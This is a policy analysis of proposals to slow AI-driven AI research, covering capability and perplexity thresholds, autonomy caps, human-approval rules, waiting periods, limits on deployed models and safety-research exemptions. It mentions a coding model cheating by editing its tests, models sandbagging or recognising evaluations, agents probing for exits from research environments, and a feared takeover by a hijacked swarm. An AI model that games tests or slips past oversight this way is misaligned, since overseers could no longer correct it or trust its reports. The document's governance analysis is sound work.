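Amodei would rather limit what models can do than cap computing power, according to the technology news site Diario TI. Under his proposal, a regulator could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The site reported that he wanted a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set the thresholds. He did not suggest any values. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop later ones, with an exception for safety work.

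A big advantage of a capability threshold over a limit on operations is that better algorithms do not weaken it. If a developer found a way to train a model that exceeds the threshold with a tenth of the computing power, the model would still exceed it.

Limiting capabilities is difficult because regulators would need to know what a model could do before anyone trained it. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but settled for counting operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes scaling laws, which researchers can use to predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power when the method stays the same. But regulators could not tell from a forecast that a model will predict text 5% better whether it will be able to hack a bank. They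 could test the finished model instead, but by then the developer could use it in secret or lose it to thieves.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a compromise in which developers use perplexity (a model's uncertainty about the next token) as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers already track perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached an agreed limit. Pachocki also considers the measure useful "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process" (quoted in Mint's *Explained*). A regulator would then not have to decide whether a person or an agent had made a particular advance.

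OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code and reports the logarithm, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been setting them. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model is as unsure of each token as if it had about 2.7 equally likely options, and 0.76 means about 2.1 options. Small changes in the score can evidently accompany large changes in capability, so a regulator could easily set the limit in the wrong place.

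Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's results on the equivalent measure, pretraining loss. He considers it a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not reflect reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

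Comparing companies' scores would also be difficult because they use different training data, test data and ways of splitting text into tokens. Microsoft's head of AI objected that the laboratories' scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A regulator could partly solve this by keeping its own secret test set and converting the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character of text. Even then, a developer would look more advanced if its training data resembled the test set.

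Perplexity may still be a better guide than the number of operations alone, because more efficient use of computing power appears to account for a large part of the recent acceleration, according to personal remarks by a METR employee known as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi. A limit on operations misses those gains, but perplexity captures the ones that come from pretraining. Pachocki wants developers to combine perplexity with other measurements. He has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for adopting it.

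A capability threshold alone would do little to stop AI-driven research. Agents below the threshold could keep improving training methods, and a developer could work out how to build a model well above it, then wait for permission to train it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing all AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international agreement, possibly along the lines of Scher and colleagues' draft. That would stop the research that a threshold allows, but it would also stop a great deal of human work that neither a training limit nor a cap on agents' computing power would affect.

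## Could limits on agents' autonomy replace a full pause?

A government could let AI-driven research continue but require people to stay in charge of it. It could limit the decisions agents make alone, the length of their tasks or the number running at once, or require human approval of their work. It could also impose a waiting period before each new model helps build the next. These measures could stop AI from taking over the research, but they would remove less of today's acceleration than a pause would. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic's plans, reports that METR found most of the gain at the company came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

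### Levels of autonomy

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its research. The index grades work by how much responsibility Claude has for it. At AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A cap on autonomy just below AL4 would have affected almost nothing in February and about a quarter of the work six months later. People could have taken over the lead on that work, so it would not necessarily have stopped.

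Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. That may be good enough to track a trend inside one company, but a developer under an order would want its projects rated just below the cap. It is also often unclear who is leading a project. If a researcher sets the goal and Claude chooses every experiment, a rater could reasonably credit either of them. The order would need its own definition of leading, and someone other than the developer would have to apply it to at least a sample of projects.

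OpenAI uses a different measure. On 6 September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

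OpenAI's term describes what a system can do, while AL4 describes how much responsibility a company gives it. An autonomy cap limits that responsibility, so a developer could own a system capable of leading research and still comply by giving it only assigned tasks. Unlike a capability threshold, the cap would not require a regulator to predict a new model's abilities. But the developer would keep the more capable system, and could let it lead research again as soon as the order ended or the developer decided to violate the order.

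### A working day under a cap

The table shows how three illustrative caps would divide a day's work on a new training method. The middle one resembles OpenAI's research intern and the last resembles AL4.

| Step | AI may only assist | AI may do assigned tasks | AI may lead under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Person | Person | Agent, within a broad goal |
| Designing the experiment | Person, with AI suggestions | Agent, following a brief | Agent |
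| Writing the code | Agent, and a person checks it | Agent | Agent |
| Starting the experiment | Person | Agent, within a fixed budget | Agent, within a fixed budget |
| Deciding what to try next | Person | Person | Agent |
| Adding the method to the next model | Person | Person | Person |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test 20 mixtures of training data overnight, and one does unexpectedly well. An agent limited to assigned tasks has to stop there and report the result in the morning, while one that may choose its own experiments can spend the rest of the night finding out why the mixture worked and testing variations on it.

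The cap slows research more when experiments are short. If each round takes six hours, an agent that chooses its own next step can complete four rounds a day, while a researcher who works from nine to five can start only two, at nine and at three. With one-hour rounds, the rate falls from 24 a day to about nine. Research that depends on training runs of several weeks would hardly slow down. A developer could recover much of the lost time by hiring researchers for night shifts, which would be expensive but would keep people involved in the decisions.

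Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI but was giving his own views, makes a similar distinction between help and control. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He also warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since researchers have long used AI this way. A ban on AI-led research would fit his view much better than a ban on research agents, but it would leave most of the current acceleration in place if METR is right about where the gain comes from.

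### Limits on task length and the number of agents

A limit on task length would make agents return to a person at regular intervals. The government could measure length by the clock or by how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Clock time is easier to check, but a four-hour limit would allow more work each time the models became faster. Human time avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate it, and for original research nobody may know how long a person would take. The order would also have to treat a series of connected tasks as one, or an agent could finish a short task and begin the next without anyone making a decision in between.

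Limiting the number of agents requires a definition of one agent. A system may start helpers for parts of a job and shut them down minutes later. A developer might also replace ten slow agents with one fast one that does the same amount of work. A cap on computing operations would limit the total work better. The number of agents still matters when people have to approve their actions, because each additional agent adds to the approvals.

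### When approval becomes a formality

An approval rule works only if people have time to understand what they are approving. The number of reviewers a developer needs at any moment is:

reviewers = agents × time per review ÷ time between requests

A developer running 30,000 agents at once, each asking for approval once an hour, would need 2,500 reviewers on duty day and night if a proper review took five minutes. With only 100 reviewers, each request would get 12 seconds. A person would still approve every experiment, but would have almost no time to evaluate it.

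If each request gets five minutes of review, 100 reviewers could oversee 1,200 agents that report hourly, or 30,000 agents that report about once every 25 hours. In the second case, each agent makes a day's worth of choices alone. The government therefore has to set approval rules together with limits on task length and the number of agents. If it sets only one of the three, the developer can adjust the others until approval provides very little oversight.

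Software teams already have a milder version of this problem. *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026), an article by a software consultant, describes teams that cannot read code as fast as their agents write it, so they deploy code that nobody understands. Output per engineer at Anthropic has risen about eightfold, so someone there who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would now need about eight hours to read the same share as carefully.

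Commercial pressure would make this worse. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman argued that companies will have strong economic reasons to let AI make more decisions once it outperforms people, partly because companies run by AI could operate much faster. Requiring human approval would then cost companies the most when agents were most capable, which is also when a mistake could do the most harm.

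A government could respond by capping the number of approvals each reviewer can give per day, so that a developer wanting more approvals would have to hire more people. Using a second AI system as the reviewer would solve the staffing problem but defeat the purpose of the rule. The government could also require approval only for a few important decisions, such as starting a new line of research, launching an experiment above a certain size or adding a method to the next frontier model. Reviewers might then have hours for each one. But the agents would still make the routine choices in between, and in research those choices can add up to a change of direction that no one deliberately approved.

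### How a waiting period limits acceleration

A waiting period would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to design its successor, and it needs no judgement about who is leading the research. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers any model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz reported, but exempts safety work. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News.

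The effect is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 120 days to develop, and each later generation takes 30% less time than the one before. The second takes 84 days, the third about 59 and the tenth fewer than five. The total time for *n* generations, with a wait of *w* days after each, is:

T = 120 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) ÷ 0.3 + *n* × *w*

With no wait, ten generations take about 389 days. Even infinitely many would take only 400, because the later ones take almost no time. With a 75-day wait after each, ten generations take about 1,139 days, and no generation can take less than 75. The wait lengthens the first generation by 63%, from 120 days to 195, but makes the tenth about 16 times as long. It therefore slows runaway progress much more than slow progress. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear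 reactor.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the assumption that each generation takes 30% less time than the last may greatly overstate the acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself, though he accepts that he could be wrong and wants better data. If every generation took 120 days, ten would take 1,200 days without a wait and 1,950 with one. The wait would still slow progress and give people time to study each model, but there would be no runaway loop to prevent.

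### Research with the previous model

The example also assumes that research stops during the wait, but a developer could carry on with its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because the developer's previous AI is only slightly behind the new one.

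Allowing for this changes the invented example a lot. If the previous model does research 30% more slowly than the new one, a developer at first loses only 22.5 days of progress during a 75-day wait. Later, the developer could finish another model before the last one had finished its wait, so several models could be waiting at once. The table shows how long it would take for the tenth new model to become available for research. With no wait, it would take 389 days.

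| Rule during each wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| All research stops | 529 days | 1,139 days |
| Research continues with older models | 438 days | 612 days |
| Research continues, but no new frontier model may be finished until the wait ends | 448 days | 908 days |

Letting research continue during a 75-day wait removes about 70% of the delay, but it also removes the guarantee that each generation takes at least 75 days. The rule in the last row restores that guarantee by limiting how often a developer can finish a frontier model. Researchers could still save up improvements during the wait and put them all into the next model, which might then be a bigger step than usual.

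Supporters of a waiting period can reply that it still achieves its main purpose, which is to keep an unexamined model from shaping its successor. Research during the wait would rely on a model that people have already had time to study. That improves safety even if superintelligence arrives only a few months later. But the benefit would shrink if agents built several generations of models while the first was still in its waiting period, because the people studying the models would fall further behind.

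### Which models would have to wait

According to Mynavi News, Amodei's legal waiting period would apply to frontier models with substantially greater capabilities. The law would have to specify how much greater, and compared with what. If it required a wait whenever a model scored at least five points higher than the previous one on a capability index, a developer could introduce three models in a row, each three points better than the last, and gain nine points without ever waiting. If the law instead compared each model with the last one to complete a wait, the second model would be six points ahead and would have to wait.

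The law also needs to define when the wait starts. Developers often continue reinforcement learning on a model that already works well, so training may have no obvious end date, and the model could do useful research before then. The law could start the wait when the developer freezes a version of the model, ban the use of any earlier version for capability research, and restart the wait if later training improves the model enough. It would also need to stop the developer from training other models on the waiting model's answers.

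Much of this drafting had yet to begin in late 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" ideas such as pacing could become policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted his statement while criticising a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated without those ideas. Amodei's November essay set out the waiting period in more detail, but Tech Trenches noted that it named no bill text or sponsor.

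Anthropic's trial might provide some of the missing definitions if the company published which models it held back and which jobs used them during the 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not say whether anyone will check or publish such a record. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Tech Trenches thinks this applies perfectly to the trial.

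### How long a wait would be enough

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, considers the proposed waiting periods "too fast". In remarks reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he argued that Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

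The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The waiting period is only one of his five principles, and a regulator with the power to block unsafe models could impose much longer delays.

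Yoon's argument on speed is stronger. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for. In their results, increasing the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or nearly two days for each extra day of waiting. If that relationship continued, a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and a wait of about six months would gain a full year. This is a rough extrapolation from two results in one forecasting model, but it suggests that an agency would have to extend the wait well beyond Amodei's range to meet his goal.

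Some critics think a year would be too short. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. Autonomy caps and waiting periods are a closer substitute for a pause if the main concern is that humans will lose control of the research, since people could keep that control while capabilities grew.

An agency deciding whether to extend a wait would also need to know what to look for. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quoted their fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". A fixed wait avoids part of this problem because it applies whether or not anyone finds a danger. To avoid the rest, the law could extend the wait until the developer had answered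 specified questions about the model, so that uncertainty would prolong the wait.

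## What could developers still do with models already in use?

A mandatory pause would probably leave existing models in service. In his work on verifying research restrictions, Scher assumes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their current models, and earning revenue from them, after they had to stop frontier research. But developers have to maintain those models, partly with the same methods they use to make models more capable. A pause order would need rules on how developers may change existing models and what customers may do with them.

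### From security fixes to new skills

| Activity | Effect on capability | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | None, but it can supply labour for AI research | Allow, with limits on research use |
| Fixing security flaws in the surrounding software | None | Allow |
| Updating misuse filters | None in the model itself | Allow, and keep a record |
| Correcting harmful behaviour | Usually small, sometimes a gain in skill | Allow small runs, with tests before release |
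| Refreshing knowledge | Small for most tasks, larger in fast-moving technical fields | Prefer search tools to further training |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | Can be large in one field | Allow small runs, but not on AI research tasks |
| Distilling a smaller model | Rarely exceeds the original, but costs much less to run | Require approval for each model |
| Reinforcement learning that adds skills | Often large | Ban |

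The first few rows are fairly easy. Misuse filters, for example, are usually separate programs that check requests and answers, so a developer can update them without changing the main model.

Harmful behaviour is harder to correct under a pause because the fix often requires more training. Suppose a coding model cheats by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass. The developer could give it thousands of programming tasks and reward only honest solutions. This would teach the model to cheat less, but could also make it a better programmer and a more useful research agent. An inspector reading the training code would see an ordinary reinforcement learning run, whether the developer wanted to stop the cheating or make the model more capable. Banning all such runs would leave customers with a model that its developer knows is faulty.

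Updating the knowledge of a model with 100 billion parameters by training it on a trillion new tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the post-training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The new text might also include the latest papers on AI research. A search tool would keep the model up to date without any training, but it could also give the model those papers.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the computing power to run, the same chips can run ten times as many research agents. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could approve a distillation run of that size if the developer trained the small model from scratch, but the run would be illegal if the developer started from an existing small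 model, because it would then count as post-training.

### How much a model can improve without new pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compares techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it produce several answers and choose the best. It measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

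Those estimates came before reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared early reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the models they were probably built from. The central estimate was a tenfold gain, approximately, with a range from none to a hundredfold. The added training probably used less than 20% more compute. The comparison depends on guesses about which model each one was built from, and on benchmarks whose answers are mostly easy to check. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, which matter a lot for AI research.

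For Anthropic's models, about half the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think longer. Since the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Models in use in late 2026 already reason at length, so their developers could not repeat all of this gain. They could still give a model more time, better tools or a program that divides a long job among several copies, without changing its parameters.

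Developers can also release a stronger model without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. An order that banned only training runs larger than GPT-4.5's would not have stopped GPT-5.

The draft treaty's list of frontier training methods leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters. A government could also freeze the tools that a developer offers and the time its model may spend on each request. But customers can build their own tools, or split a long problem into several requests. These limits would be hard to enforce and would make ordinary products worse, so restricting the use of existing models for AI research would probably be better than trying to keep their performance constant.

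### Tests for a permitted change

There is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, according to a study for the European Commission's research centre (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*). A regulator can measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, or use a proxy such as the computing power that went into the change, but either way someone has to choose a threshold.

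A compute cap is the easiest test to apply, but the amount of compute a change uses is a poor guide to what the change does. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a cap of 10²³ FLOP would be 1% of the training compute. It would block the harmless trillion-token refresh, as well as a reasoning upgrade that used anything close to 20%, but allow many of the low-compute improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

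The order would also have to specify what counts towards the cap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, with a 2023 American executive order that left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The cap would be much looser if developers could leave out the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

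Another test would freeze the model's score on a set of capability benchmarks, with a small tolerance. This directly measures what the order is meant to control, but scores are noisy. Suppose a model passes 60% of 400 tasks. On a fresh set of 400 equally difficult tasks, the same model would score more than two percentage points higher about 28% of the time by chance. Reducing that to 5% would take more than 3,000 tasks in each set, which would be expensive if each task took hours.

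An average score can also hide a model's improvement at AI research if the model gets worse at something else, so the regulator would need separate scores for research skills. Deliberate underperformance is another problem, because developers, who normally want high scores, would want low ones under this rule. Scher notes that evaluation methods are not robust to models that are increasingly aware of being tested. He concludes that a measured gain can show that an investigation is needed, but not whether someone broke the rules.

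A stable capability score also wouldn't show that a change was safe. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning reduced a model's rate of recommending urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. A test of programming ability could easily miss that, so developers would need to run behavioural tests on a repair as well.

A regulator could approve a list of changes in advance instead of judging each one after the fact. The US Food and Drug Administration can do this for medical devices, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains. When the agency authorises a device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes, such as retraining. The manufacturer then needs no new application for a change that follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria. The agency's guidance recommends recording any change that fails and leaving it out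 of the product.

A list of permitted changes would suit routine upkeep, but its wording matters. Allowing "reinforcement learning to correct cheating" would also allow the programming practice described earlier, while banning reinforcement learning altogether would deprive developers of one of their main ways to correct behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can establish in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. The regulator would therefore need to test the results of even listed changes. It could put a low compute cap on each one and use capability scores to decide which to investigate.

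### The European Union's one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a modified model counts as new. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that it took to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute training the original took, and the model belongs to the AI Act's most capable class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

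This test would not suit a pause, mainly because it does not apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts is part of that model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, draws the same conclusion. If a pause used this definition, OpenAI could do unlimited reinforcement learning on an existing model without it counting as a new one.

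Extending the test to original developers would not be enough, because a threshold of one-third of the original training compute is too high. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 100 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. The early reasoning upgrades that Epoch AI studied would have fallen below a one-third threshold.

The Commission set the threshold for a different purpose. It wanted to decide who should take on duties such as documentation and risk assessment, while sparing most companies that fine-tune models. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case still needs its own assessment. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that uncertainty about modified models persists because the Act does not clearly define an AI model.

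Some of the reasoning behind the test would be more useful in a pause than the number. The Commission wanted to identify modifications that cause a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", which is closer to what a pause would need to control. The Commission also suggests that control of the model's parameters may help to show who modified it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, the developer usually keeps the parameters. An order could count that fine-tuning as the developer's own, to stop developers from getting round the limit by asking a customer to pay for an upgrade.

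### Customers who use a model for AI research

An order that stopped developers from using their own models to improve their AI, but let them keep selling access to those models, would allow AI-driven research to continue. A start-up could rent Claude from Anthropic, use it to develop a better training method, and sell the method to a frontier developer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers could also rent each other's models.

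A rule could bar customers from using the models for specified kinds of AI research. Large companies would have strong reasons to obey it, especially if the order made buyers liable as well as sellers. But the rule would have to distinguish frontier research from ordinary machine learning. A hospital training a small model to sort scans uses much of the same software as a company training a language model. If Claude helps the hospital's programmer make that software run faster, the improvement may help both.

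Developers could enforce the rule with filters that examine requests, tool use and answers. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but would find it hard to prove to outside inspectors that the filter covers everything. Customers could also disguise their work, for example by dividing a project into small tasks that look like normal programming.

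Even an accurate filter could interrupt a lot of legitimate coding. A service might have 10 million coding sessions a day, of which 50,000 involve forbidden research. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45,000 forbidden sessions and 99,500 legitimate ones. If the developer blocked every flagged session, more than two thirds of the blocks would be mistakes. If people spent five minutes reviewing each flagged session, the developer would need about 1,500 reviewers working eight-hour days.

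Checking each account's record over several weeks would reduce mistakes, because a web designer might trigger the filter once while a research group would trigger it constantly. The remaining mistakes would mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles AI research, such as engineers who build medical or industrial models. They would need a quick way to appeal, and some would have to show their code to a supplier that might also be a competitor.

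Checking customers could reduce the need for screening. A developer could verify the identity and business of its largest customers, refuse to supply research agents to other AI developers, and require resellers to make the same checks, since one coding app may send requests from thousands of programmers through a single account. Small customers could go unchecked unless their use grew or several accounts appeared to be working together.

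A small customer could still make a useful discovery, since many of the advances Barnett studied needed only a few chips. But replacing the work of a frontier laboratory's agents would take far more use of the model, which would be easier to notice. Checks on large accounts would therefore address most of the labour that a pause is meant to remove, and would disrupt ordinary programmers less than blocking every suspicious request.

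The most restrictive option would be to let monitored chips run only models that cannot do the forbidden research. Scher suggests that developers might remove the relevant knowledge or train models to refuse, but no current method is robust. A model that reliably lacked the skills for this research would probably also be much worse at advanced programming. This option could force developers to withdraw their best coding products from customers who are not involved in AI research.

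## How could safety research be exempted?

A mandatory pause would need an exemption for safety research, because most proposals would lift the pause only once that research had succeeded. But much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more capable, and developers subject to the pause would have a strong reason to label their other research as safety research. No single test reliably separates safety research from capabilities research. The best arrangement is probably a fixed allowance of computing power for projects that the developer registers in advance, with stricter review of projects that train models or let agents choose the experiments.

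Some supporters and opponents of a halt agree that safety research needs an exemption. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until researchers have solved the main problems of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Their halt could never end if it also stopped alignment research. Amodei opposes a halt, but argued in September that even a slowdown would be an "empty exercise" unless developers used the time well. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period accordingly exempts alignment, security and other safety work.

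A safety exemption could cover more research than the pause stops. If a laboratory used 3% of its chips for safety research before a pause order and 30% a month later, some of the increase might reflect a sincere change of priorities and some might be existing research relabeled as safety work. An outsider who saw only the totals could not tell how much had been relabeled.

### Safety work that makes models more capable

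Training models to follow instructions is the clearest case of overlap between safety and capabilities research. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presented its method as a way to align models with what users want. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training made the small model far more useful without giving it more knowledge than the large one, though it slightly worsened performance on some academic tests. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT.

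Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, raises capability less directly. Researchers at Anthropic who were only trying to understand existing models described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used a small test based on this behaviour to find out what a rival type of network was missing, then designed a component to supply it. A hybrid of their design and a transformer slightly outperformed an ordinary transformer.

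An evaluation consists of tasks and a way to grade the answers, which is also most of what a developer needs for reinforcement learning. If someone writes 500 realistic tasks to test whether a model can run AI experiments on its own, a developer could use the same tasks to train it to do so.

Security work overlaps least with capabilities research. Protecting the servers that hold a model's parameters doesn't make the model better at anything. The overlap grows when AI does the security work, as it did when OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. A developer could argue that it needs to train models that are better at hacking to test its defences.

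### Safety scores that rise with capability

A regulator could try to identify safety research by its effect on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether those benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. For each of many models, they combined results on standard capability tests into a single score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

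Several safety benchmarks have closely tracked general capability, including widely used tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, watch its truthfulness score go up and report progress on safety. Other benchmarks have behaved differently. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, for instance, because they knew more about weapons.

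The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09, because it also rewards correct answers. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely followed capability, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

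A regulator could correct for this by counting only the part of a safety gain that the capability gain does not explain. If safety scores usually rise by 0.8 points for each point of capability, and a project adds five points to both, the regulator would attribute four points of the safety gain to capability and credit the project with one. The correction needs results from many comparable models, and a one-point difference could easily be noise.

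A correlation across models also doesn't show that research on the correlated problem is worthless. Truthful answers are valuable even if larger models give more of them. But during a pause, the work most worth protecting is on failures that greater capability won't fix or will make more dangerous. Amodei feared such a failure after the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

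### Agents that do alignment research

An exemption would also have to specify whether research agents may do safety work. A developer could assign them to alignment problems, such as how to stop a model from cheating on its tasks.

If agents can do useful alignment research, an order to switch them all off would slow the work that has to succeed before the pause can end. The slowdown would grow as safety teams came to rely on agents as heavily as other researchers do.

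Safety research is hard to exempt because an agent trying to correct a fault in a model works in much the same way as an agent trying to make the model a better programmer. Each proposes a change to the training, runs an experiment, reads the score and tries again. A developer could turn one into the other by replacing the program that calculates the score. An exemption for "alignment agents" in general would therefore let developers keep running a system that needs only a new objective to do automated capability research.

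### Four possible tests

A team might train a model to find mistakes in code written by agents, so that human reviewers can keep up with the agents. This is safety work by most definitions. But a developer could also use the same model to grade a coding model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and better grading usually makes the coding model more capable.

One test is the **stated purpose** of the research, which Anthropic uses for its waiting period. The company promises not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The critic would pass, since the team is aiming at better oversight, but so would almost any other project that a developer described carefully. Under the legal version that Amodei proposes, a model in its waiting period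 could not be "used to enhance" the capabilities of future frontier models. That wording seems to depend on the work's effect rather than its aim, so it could prohibit a project that Anthropic's wording allows.

Purpose is more useful after the fact. If a company registered a project as oversight research but its internal messages discussed how much the project would improve the next coding model, investigators could use those messages to show that the company had lied.

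**Method.** The order could list permitted techniques, such as examining a model's internal activity or testing it without changing its parameters, and ban the rest. An engineer could apply this rule without guessing at anyone's motives. But it would forbid the critic, which requires training, along with most attempts to correct a model's behaviour. It would also permit the interpretability research that helped Fu and colleagues design their network. Automated checks have the same problem. Scher describes an AI system that reads a developer's code and flags forbidden research, and his example of a violation is a new training algorithm, a category that includes many alignment methods.

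A regulator could exempt projects based on their results, allowing any that leave capability unchanged. This criterion directly addresses what the pause is meant to limit, but the regulator could apply it only after the work was done. Even if the regulator ordered the developer to delete a model that turned out too capable, the researchers would remember how they made it. Projects that produce an idea but no model would pass automatically, because there would be no model to test. A critic model, which grades other models, might score no higher on a general capability test than the model it came from, and the gain would appear months later in another model it had graded.

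**Prior approval** would let reviewers judge each project on all the evidence, including what the developer might do with the results. They could approve the critic on condition that nobody used it as a grader. The main drawbacks are delay and a shortage of reviewers, since many of the people who understand the research are employed by the developers. Research also changes direction, so a plan that was harmless in January may lead to a more efficient training method by March, after the review has ended.

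### The pause on gain-of-function research

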